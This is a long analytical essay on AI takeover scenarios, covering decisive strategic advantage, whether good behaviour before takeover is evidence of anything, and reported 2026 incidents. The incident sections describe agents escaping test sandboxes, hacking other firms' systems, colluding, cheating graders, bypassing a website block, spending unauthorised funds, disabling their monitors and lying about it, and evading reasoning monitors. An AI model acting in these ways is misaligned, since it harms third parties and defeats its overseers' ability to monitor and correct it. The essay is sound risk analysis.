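| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other forms of control would hold a strong AGI |
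| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an intelligence explosion or run into outside obstacles |

The two sides also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely thought so. It shortened its forecasts during 2026 and might no longer agree. Both sides expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, AI overtook the forecast about scientific discovery within about a year. Neither side would have been very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get distracted, fail to book the flight, and then lie about it.

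The policy most relevant to a decisive moment is their shared rule that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* team would consider relaxing the rule once developers had rigorously shown that an AI was aligned or under adequate control.

Such a rule would block many of the ways an AI could become able to win, but it might not prevent the takeover in *AI 2027*. Officials in that story keep their formal authority but accept nearly all of Agent-5's recommendations, so a government could follow the rule and still lose control to its AI adviser.

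## Whether gradual stories still contain a first moment of success

In Drexler's model, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's, AI systems never become able to defeat people. The slower stories by Christiano, Critch and Kulveit end with people unable to take back control, but most of them give no date for the shift in power. There is a short argument that there must have been one.

1. Early in the story, if people tried to reverse course and AI systems resisted, the systems would fail.
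2. By the end of the story, they would succeed.
3. On every day in between, there is a fact about which of these would happen.
4. So there was a first day on which they would have succeeded, even if nobody noticed it and no system tried.

If resistance would fail on one day and succeed on a later one, there must be a first day on which it would succeed. This is true even if the change takes thirty years, or if the systems lose their advantage again a week later.

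Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also argue that until AI systems can win, people see only how they behave when resistance would fail. Good behaviour during that period doesn't directly test what the systems will do once they can win.

### Support for the argument

Carl Shulman's comments on *What failure looks like* support the premise about the end of the story. He says that by then every effective army is robotic, and AI systems control a military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. Christiano replied that people would presumably lose before AI systems were that strong, and Shulman agreed that AI could act earlier because humanity isn't united in practice. Christiano worried that stressing disunity would make unity look like a solution when it only delays the problem. If people do lose earlier, the day a robot army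 could beat a united humanity is only the latest possible date for first feasible success.

In 2021 Christiano told Filan that people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. They would have no comparably efficient alternative, so opting out would require very difficult coordination, and the AI systems could also stop them. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If those systems turned out to want the wrong things, it would be much worse than finding that some employees had embezzled a little money. It would be like finding that the employees had seized the machinery needed to replace them.

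Only the second of Christiano's reasons involves an AI that resists and wins. If people merely depend on AI too much to give it up, the same counting argument shows that there was a last day when they could have done so, which may be a point of no return. It doesn't show that AI systems ever became able to defeat people. Gradual stories often provide good grounds for a point of no return but leave open whether there was a first feasible success.

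Yudkowsky and Soares describe their version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in its online supplement, under *A Closer Look at Before and After*. "Before" is the period in which AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. "After" begins when a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. They compare testing an AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

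An AI that could stop its makers from retraining it but couldn't kill everyone would belong to neither period. The first moment when an AI could succeed might come between the two, since an AI can defeat human control without killing anyone.

### Which AIs would have to act

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines the common claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He connects that try to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone. People are safe until then because AIs lack this ability, but afterwards they depend on AIs choosing not to use it.

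A first day on which AI systems could succeed needn't be alarming by itself. In Carlsmith's example, a sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, because the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. Similarly, the first day on which AI systems could succeed is dangerous only to the extent that they might try.

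Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind | What would be enough to defeat people | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI seeks power without help from others | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to coordinate do so | Harder, though people could limit communication between AIs and rely on them less for protection |
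| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because limiting communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each case |

A story can therefore have several first days on which success is feasible, depending on what counts as success, and the earliest may be the least dangerous. Suppose ten AI systems each run a tenth of a country's essential services. In 2030 people could cope unless at least five systems revolted in the same month, but by 2038 any one system could win alone. If each has a 1% chance of revolting in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least five revolt together is about one in 40 million, while the chance that at least one revolts is almost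 10%. If success means a joint revolt, it first became feasible in 2030, when there was almost no danger.

That changes if the systems share a flaw. If all ten would revolt in the same 1% of months, the risk in 2030 is already 1% a month. Carlsmith also points out that when people catch one AI seeking power, the others' position may get worse, which gives them a reason to act quickly even without a plan.

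He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over. But the protection might have to come from other AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI assistant that nobody understands might require another AI. This can still leave people exposed to a coordinated takeover, because the attacker and its guards might succeed together even if none of them could alone.

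This doesn't follow automatically, because the guards might have no unmonitored way to communicate, and some of the protection could come from AI tools that aren't agents or from technology whose safety people can verify. Carlsmith still expects that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably become able to win by coordinating.

### Which people they would have to defeat

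Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks it makes no sense to look for the level of intelligence at which an AI could take over the world. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she called takeover "a two-place function", because it depends on how people respond as well as on what the AI can do. She expects a very wide range of ability levels at which AIs would surpass human experts but couldn't defeat humanity on their own.

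The argument still holds despite this objection if it specifies who is trying to reverse course. In a hypothetical case, a company's board might lose the ability to shut down its AI in 2031, its government in 2034, and all the major governments together in 2037, so the first day of success would differ for each. If the governments joined forces in 2035, the AI would lose the advantage it had gained a year earlier and would not regain it until 2037.

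One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to the premise about how the story begins, arguing that no "we" exists that could stop everyone in the world from doing a particular kind of research, at least without a cataclysm. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest, and it works mainly by controlling access to physical materials. Another reader asked whether anyone now has the control that people are supposed to lose, and suggested calling the danger a failure to gain control.

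Both readers may be right about politics without refuting the premise. If governments tried to stop AI development today and failed, it would probably be because of their own disagreements rather than resistance from AI systems. But this does show that the argument can't start from a world where humanity is firmly in charge.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman described a possible ending in which AI systems never take over the whole world. The AI systems of the United States and China take over both countries, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. AI-controlled and human-controlled states then both survive indefinitely. In this ending, there is a first day when a takeover could succeed in the United States and another in China, but perhaps no such day for the world as a whole.

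Shulman thought most halfway outcomes would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would then lose nearly everything. If he was right, the patchwork would be unusual, and most stories would end with AI systems either clearly able to win or clearly on people's side. Even the second ending could include a first day, as Christiano's optimistic futures do.

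### A boundary without an exact date

Carlsmith doubts that an AI always gets a decisive advantage at a specific point. Every attempt has some chance of success, so there may be only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before. Saying that success first becomes feasible when the odds pass 50% gives an exact date, but that date depends on the chosen threshold.

Suppose the chance of success is 10% in January 2030 and rises by one percentage point a month. It reaches 40% in July 2032, 50% in May 2033 and 60% in March 2034. If "able to win" could reasonably mean a chance at any of these levels, each meaning gives a different first day, and those days are spread over about 20 months. The change is still real, because the chance reaches 90% by September 2036.

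The AIs' chance of winning can also fall, as it does when peace returns to a country whose AI systems could win only in wartime. There is still a first day on which they could have won, but knowing that it has passed wouldn't tell people whether they are too late. Getting through that day safely doesn't end the danger either. Carlsmith notes that more powerful AIs may follow, each with its own opportunity. If every new model able to win had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none of 50 such models tried would be about 60%.

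One reader of his essay complained that if AI kills everyone, there will of course have been some moment when this became inevitable, and saying so adds no information. The reader is mostly right, since knowing that there will be a first day doesn't help anyone predict its date or what AI systems will do then. The argument matters for safety mainly because of the further step about evidence, which also draws the most serious opposition.

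### Whether earlier behaviour is a guide

In the discussion of *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher accepted that AI might one day be powerful and widespread enough to cause a catastrophe if all the models suddenly turned malicious, but not that this would come as a surprise. Many generations of models would come first, doing an intern's work, then a manager's, and perhaps later running a town and a province. They would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected failures of growing size along the way, so if disaster came, people would have had "many shots and missed them all."

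The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in a 2025 review, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill rejects the claim that gradual progress helps little because people still get only one try. In his picture, humans first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with it on the next one, and so on, so they don't have to align a superintelligence by themselves. People would also learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like.

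Bensinger answers with the example of a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because he gives the general only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually grows large enough for a coup. Tests run while the general couldn't succeed don't reliably show what he would do once he could.

A small change in the odds can also produce a large change in behaviour. If the general has privately decided to wait for 10,000 soldiers, he obeys with 9,999 and rebels when he gets one more. Until then, the ruler would see years of loyalty and no trend. But if there were many disloyal generals with different amounts of patience, some would probably rebel too early and fail, and the ruler would learn a good deal from them before a rebellion could succeed.

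How much people can learn from good behaviour depends on how patient a hostile AI would be. Suppose they initially think a family of ten successive models is equally likely to be loyal or hostile, then watch all ten and see no sign of hostility. If each hostile model has a 20% chance of giving itself away, independently of the others, the chance that the family is hostile falls from 50% to about 10%. If each has only a 1% chance, the family is still more than 47% likely to be hostile.

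The researcher thought it very unlikely that a model would care only about taking over and also be content to leave that to a later generation. Another participant asked what would happen if hostile AIs were perfectly allied, so that each was as happy for a successor to take over as to do it itself, which would give them good reason to wait. Under the earlier rule for acting or waiting, an AI that expects to be replaced and places no value on its successor's victory has reason to strike early, which would support the researcher's view. So the disagreement depends partly on whether AIs care about later models.

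People could also try to convince a weak AI that it can win, and see what it does. Since an AI acts on what it believes, this would test its choices even though any attempt to win would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a test covers only AIs gullible enough to believe the deception. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Those are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to a superintelligence, but it could still be useful for the next model, which might be only slightly harder to fool.

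Their other reply is that failures along the way help only people who know how to interpret them. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic and monitored its submersible's hull with sensors. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. The company had the evidence it needed but no good theory of when a carbon-fibre hull would fail, and nobody there treated the change as an emergency. The vessel made several more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

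Bensinger claims only that work on present AI is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill replied under Bensinger's post that he still couldn't see how anyone could be so confident of this, especially if near-human AIs help with the research and people secure extra time. He suggested that the risk of an AI takeover was between 1% and 40%. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, which would leave some time to study each new system.

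In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even today's supposedly slow progress is so fast that people effectively get one chance, though with plenty of warnings before it. The number of chances therefore depends on how long it takes to understand a failure as well as on how smoothly AI improves. If researchers need a year to understand a failure and a much more capable model arrives every three months, four such models will have arrived by the time they finish.

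According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. The counting argument supports this conclusion better than Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger one. It shows that there may be a period for which people have no direct test, but not that everything they learned earlier will fail in that period.

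### The Production Web: no one sets out to win

In the Production Web, competition makes automated companies impossible to shut down, though none of them intends this. A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the most likely near-term failure would begin similarly. In this reader's view, the systems and organisations that succeed as AI improves would be those with less meaningful human control, and any decisive advantage for AIs would come later, as a result.

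The argument holds even though the companies have no such plan, because first feasible success depends on what would happen if they resisted, and they can reach a strong position without aiming for it. If Critch's facilities are defended well enough to withstand a government's attempt to close them, there was a first day when this was true.

On that day, the companies would have had what Carlsmith calls a short-term correlation advantage, because they have no common plan. Independent systems seldom all act at once, but a general shutdown order would threaten every company on the same day. By trying to take control back, people would set off simultaneous resistance that the companies had never arranged. In the example of the ten systems, the order would make a coincidence with odds of one in 40 million quite likely.

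In the version where a shutdown would mean civil war, some of the people who depend on the companies would fight on their side. The first point at which the companies could win would then come earlier than if the machines had to defeat a united population.

In the Production Web as Critch tells it, then, there is a decisive moment, but no one observes it because no one gives the order that would reveal it until the moment has passed. There would be no such moment only if the facilities would obey and people were trapped because they couldn't live without them. In that version no AI ever defeats people, though there is still a last day on which they could have escaped.

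### Wei Dai's merging firms

Wei Dai's variant, also in the comments on *What failure looks like*, begins with economic competition and ends with a treacherous turn. AI-run companies could grow much larger than human ones because AIs work together more easily than people do. They could merge their goals and become clones of one another. Some countries try to prevent such mergers for ideological or safety reasons. Others allow them to get ahead, until a single AI controls the whole economy. That AI eventually gains a decisive advantage over humanity and turns on it.

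Christiano thought AIs' ability to cooperate so easily would make his own scenarios worse without changing their broad outline. Dai wasn't sure, because this ability seemed a separate problem from getting AIs to do what people want.

Mergers reduce the number of systems that have to agree. Suppose 32 companies could already defeat their government if they all revolted, and every year the remaining companies merge in pairs until, after five years, there is one. Their combined strength stays the same. But if each system independently has a 50% chance of favouring a revolt, the chance that all of them favour it rises from about one in 4 billion with 32 companies to one in 16 with four, and to one in two with a single company. Real mergers would also combine the systems' goals, so a loyal AI might make the merged system less hostile.

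In this example, the companies could have won by coordinating before the first merger. The mergers give that advantage to a single AI, which no longer has to persuade anyone. Dai's AI waits longer, until it can defeat the rest of humanity. It could probably have resisted its own government earlier, while foreign armies were still strong enough to intervene. So the AI could first succeed earlier if it only has to keep control of one country than if it has to defeat the world.

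Dai suggested that the pressure to merge could do harm even without a revolt. AIs with clearly defined goals might merge more easily, so companies would have a reason to fix those goals early. The AIs could end up permanently pursuing versions of human values that people would reject if they understood their own values better. The point of no return would then come when the goals became fixed, even though no AI ever defected.

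Dai's story still has a decisive moment, but it follows a long series of lawful mergers rather than the release of one very capable AI from a laboratory, as in Bostrom's picture. The moment would be easier to foresee than in the Production Web, because regulators could track the falling number of independent systems running the economy. A country that banned mergers could delay the point at which its own AI systems could defeat it, but the ban wouldn't stop a merged AI in a neighboring country from growing strong enough to defeat the country.

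## The warning signs each scenario predicts, and what had been seen by December 2026

In nearly all of these scenarios, something goes visibly wrong before AI systems are able to win. The scenarios differ on what people would see, how early they would see it, and whether anyone would do much about it.

| Scenario | Predicted sign | Timing relative to first feasible success | Do people act on it? |
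|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Signs of deception and sabotaged research | Months before | No |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same, then contradictory lies | Months before | Yes |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Hospital deaths, then ambiguous tests | Over a year before | Yes, but the AI escapes |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AIs reporting on one another | Years before | Yes |
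| "What failure looks like", Part I | Statistics that improve while life doesn't | Before and after | They fix the statistics |
| "What failure looks like", Part II | Small frauds and seizures | Before | They repair each one |
| Production Web | Boards and regulators losing track | Probably before | Too late |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Falling human share of income and influence | No clear first success | They can't coordinate |
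| Comprehensive AI services | Small failures in weaker systems | Before, if it ever comes | Yes, by building defences |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Ordinary accidents | No first success in the period covered | Yes, through institutions |

The last column is better evidence of why each scenario was written than of how people respond to warnings. For instance, AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending and Plan A to show people keeping control, so the people in them had to act.

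Many of the signs would fit several rows. An agent that cheats on a task and lies about it could belong in *AI 2027* or in either part of Christiano's story. It could also be the kind of ordinary defect that Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to find and fix. Some observations would do more to tell the stories apart:

- An agent that cheats only to finish its task probably wants a good score. One that gathers access it can use after the task is over looks more like the influence-seeking systems of Part II.
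- If AI systems regularly expose one another's misconduct, Drexler's model gains support. If they cover for one another, *AI 2027* does.
- After a serious failure, the normal-technology view expects organisations to take permissions away from AI. Christiano and Critch expect them to patch the fault and go on delegating.

### The value of a quiet record

Suppose that 20% of systems like the one under review are waiting to defect, and that a waiting system has a 95% chance of doing nothing suspicious for a year, while a loyal one never does anything suspicious. Out of 1,000 such systems, 190 of the 200 waiting ones and all 800 loyal ones would do nothing suspicious that year. The chance that a system with a clean year is waiting to defect is therefore 190 in 990, or about 19%.

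If each year were independent of the last, it would take 16 quiet years to bring the chance below 10%. The years probably aren't independent, because a system with good reasons to keep quiet one year will usually have the same reasons the next.

The example also assumes, generously, that loyal systems never do anything suspicious. If they do so 4% of the time, through carelessness or badly worded instructions, a quiet year leaves the chance at 19.8%, and a suspicious incident raises it only to about 24%. So neither a quiet year nor a single incident should change anyone's mind much, unless the incident is of a kind that loyal systems hardly ever cause.

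According to AI News, OpenAI was monitoring tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in early 2026, and by March it had seen no alert of the highest severity. In May, models in training began to leave each other unauthorised messages, and in July they broke into another company's systems. The March record may have been accurate about the agents it covered, but the later incidents began outside that group.

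Slower indicators can be measured without catching a system misbehaving. One is the share of decisions that people can still reverse. A tax office, for example, could pick 100 kinds of automated decision each year and ask its staff to overturn and redo them by hand within a week. If they managed 90 in the first year, 82 in the second and 74 in the third, the office could predict that at that rate they would manage fewer than half in the seventh, even without knowing whether its software was loyal.

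Such a drill would be most useful in the slow scenarios, where dependence builds up over years. However, software might cooperate with a drill and still obstruct the real thing, and a drill wouldn't show when success first became feasible. But it would give people a trend to debate, which a record without incidents does not.

### How *AI 2027* did on 2025

*AI 2027* made the most checkable predictions of the scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. They found that the quantities it forecast had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

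| Subject | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this would give that subject too much weight. The result for how long a coding task AI can complete depends on which trajectory is used for comparison. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the group's own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one on its published graph. The two trajectories differ because the graph contained an error.

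If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's rate, AI would have advanced from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The group's November forecast, which again puts the crucial research abilities at about 2027, has since superseded both estimates.

Very few of the predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded concern alignment. *AI 2027* predicted that the models of late 2025 would flatter researchers and, in staged demonstrations, hide evidence that they had failed at a task. It also predicted no unprompted incident in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave one possible counterexample, the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, though this was partly due to users'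 prompts.

This evidence does little to distinguish *AI 2027* from competing accounts, because Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that capabilities may advance quickly, and Christiano's story needs AI to be profitable enough for everyone to adopt it. The size of the lead distinguishes them better. A lead of 0–2 months is much closer to Veld's variation, where OpenBrain's rivals are a month behind, than to *AI 2027*, where the company's American competitors hardly matter. A closer race isn't necessarily safer, since the committee in *AI 2027* votes to continue when a competitor is two months behind.

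### What OpenAI's agents did

The most serious incident of 2026, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", took place during the company's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells, and the main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

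The agents were mostly trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have had no solution, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer, which they had got by cheating. They kept going, in many cases for days, because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

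This is close to Part I, in which systems learn to pursue a score and people discover too late what the score leaves out. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, as influence-seeking systems would. An agent that seeks access to pass a test looks the same as one that seeks it for its own sake until the test is over, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish which kind these were.

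The incident counts against Drexler's argument that designers can keep AI systems from colluding. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and, in many of these settings, no way to talk to one another. They found ways anyway, then divided up the work and traded expertise. Drexler proposes that designers prevent this by controlling what each system can see, but one of the world's leading AI companies failed to do so. He might reply that these agents were near-copies with similar goals, which he also advises against.

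But the group was much less coordinated than the hive mind in *AI 2027*. Some agents ignored requests to pause and got in the others' way. One stopped after recognising that the attack was unauthorised, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Unlike the scenario's Agent-4, they also carelessly left extensive written evidence in their messages and recorded reasoning, which OpenAI later used to reconstruct what they had done.

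OpenAI went back through its records and found more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 by 16 October. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data. The model found a way round the block and downloaded 24 years of records, after the question of whether this was ethical had come up several times in its reasoning. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

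In the hospital case, the AI that graded the model's work marked some of the offending answers wrong and others right. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that such lapses matter a great deal, because a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, and training then makes the cheating more common. Christiano had described the same mechanism in 2019. The incident of 6 October went further, since the agent at fault was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

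### Two agents and their monitors

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases that look more like defection, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On 3 October an agent repairing some software switched off automatic alerts to the security team, on the grounds that someone had told it not to send messages during an earlier, different job. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the result would match an existing example. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

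Both agents had considered whether they should preserve the monitoring. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring turned off.

These cases appear to be of a new kind. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that runs to mid-2026, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked again. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

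A hostile AI like Agent-4 would have reason to weaken its monitors, as would the systems in Part II. A loyal but literal-minded one might do it by accident. To tell these apart, researchers could compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other components that get in their way. Over-persistence is a good explanation if agents copying a program drop the monitor about as often as any other part that doesn't match, but not if they drop it three times as often. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The false denial is harder to excuse, though an agent can also be wrong about what it has done.

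The published cases are also an incomplete record. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission. The week before, the group had identified a German coding wiki to which the agents had reportedly made over 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

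So the number 19 reflects what OpenAI looked for, found and chose to publish. A sharp rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are getting worse or that people are searching harder. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic's models had also escaped a test environment, and both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

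### Models that can tell they are being tested

The cases above came to light largely because OpenAI could read its agents' written reasoning, but this may get harder. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

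Bostrom's treacherous turn, *AI 2027* and Part II all require an AI that can recognise when it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have moved closer to that ability, but this doesn't show whether it would use it to behave well only during tests.

The finding matters mainly because it changes how much other evidence can show. A waiting system that never slips when it recognises a test will pass that test every time, as a loyal one does. In the invented example, the chance that the system is waiting therefore stays at 20% however many such tests it passes. Records from ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being watched, then become more valuable than any laboratory test.

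The slowdown ending and Plan A also rely on readable reasoning to keep people in control. In late 2026 AI companies could still read a good deal of their models' reasoning, but at OpenAI it was becoming less readable.

### Ninety-two days

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and the damage seems to have been slight. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

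OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

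The total delay was about 92 days. For up to 54 of them OpenAI didn't know, for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency, and for the last nine the news was passing through the Australian government. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, roughly three months separate the first evidence against Agent-4 from the last date on which people had a plausible chance of control. A warning that took as long as the Medicare report would have reached the head of government at about the time that chance ended.

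The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody thought the Medicare breach was an emergency, while the researchers in *AI 2027* knew they might be facing one. The breach is weak evidence for any particular scenario, because an agent that hacks a website to get statistics could appear in almost all of them, including Narayanan and Kapoor's. The delay is more informative, because most scenarios that end well assume that bad news reaches someone with authority within days or weeks.

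### The missing figures on dependence

The slow scenarios make predictions about people, and the public record on these is poor, although there are plenty of figures on how much people use AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted in their grading that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their median gain in coding speed at about twofold. But METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools found that they slowed open-source programmers down.

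Such numbers measure how much people use AI and how much it helps them. They don't measure whether a company could go back to doing the work itself, or how often a minister overrules an AI's advice and still gets the intended result. There seems to be no published series on either question for companies or governments, though Christiano, Critch and Kulveit would need something close to this data to test their stories. A firm that has dismissed half its programmers may be unable to manage without AI, even if a programmer who works twice as fast with it could.

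In the summer of 2026, OpenAI unintentionally carried out something like a drill when it quarantined the model behind the Hugging Face incident and delayed its most advanced training runs. At that point, a leading company could still stop its own models and was willing to accept the consequences. But no customers relied on that internal model, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a hospital or a tax office could stop using a model it relied on.

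### Whether people act on warnings

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that most takeover stories overstate how competent humans would be. The AI in these stories has to be extraordinarily capable because its opponents are at least fairly competent. The post suggests scenarios in which a moderately capable AI faces a civilisation that handles new dangers badly. Companies drop a safety technique because it adds 2% to their costs, officials order a laboratory to turn off its filters, and people openly help an AI that is plainly hostile. People are indifferent to early warnings, including deaths, or managers treat them as a personnel problem.

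It supports this with real blunders. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the most sexually explicit text possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting her messages.

These anecdotes were chosen to make a point, and one could draw up a similar list for airlines, which are very safe. But the argument also affects the dates, which the post leaves mostly implicit. If the defenders are incompetent, an AI could first win earlier, possibly by years, with no change in any model. The conspiracy also wouldn't have to be perfectly hidden, because the AI would win even if people saw the signs.

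One reader replied that blundering would make a sharp transition less likely, and that a big enough accident might wreck the chip factories or research laboratories but leave survivors, which would delay anything worse. Another hoped for a near miss that would frighten organisations into being careful. A third pointed out that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent.

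The Hugging Face incident, four months later, is a fair test of the post's pessimism. The missed warnings support it, and no model had to deceive anyone for them to be missed. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. When a security problem came up on 5 July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. Three days later the agents were exchanging messages again.

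OpenAI later did much more than the post had led readers to expect. It cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, extended its monitoring to all of those runs, and let METR and Redwood Research investigate independently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down," and said the company had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. Mowshowitz quoted the remarks on the blog thezvi.

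The Australian government also responded, commissioning a rapid review and accepting all 18 of its recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed time limits. Work is also under way on a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties. The government wants to introduce legislation in 2027 but has not published the review's findings.

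Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover incidents like these. OpenAI's disclosures in the US are voluntary. Kokotajlo, who writes AI scenarios, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to AI Futures Project.

This record doesn't fit the race ending of *AI 2027* very well, since a company slowed down when it found its models misbehaving. Part II, which describes sensible repairs and growing reliance on AI, fits somewhat better. By mid-October Astra was OpenAI's flagship model, although the company had found Astra's reasoning less revealing. In July, when OpenAI took a different misaligned model out of internal use to add safeguards, Mowshowitz had complained that his readers and everyone else had "become numb to all this" and now expected models to be misaligned.

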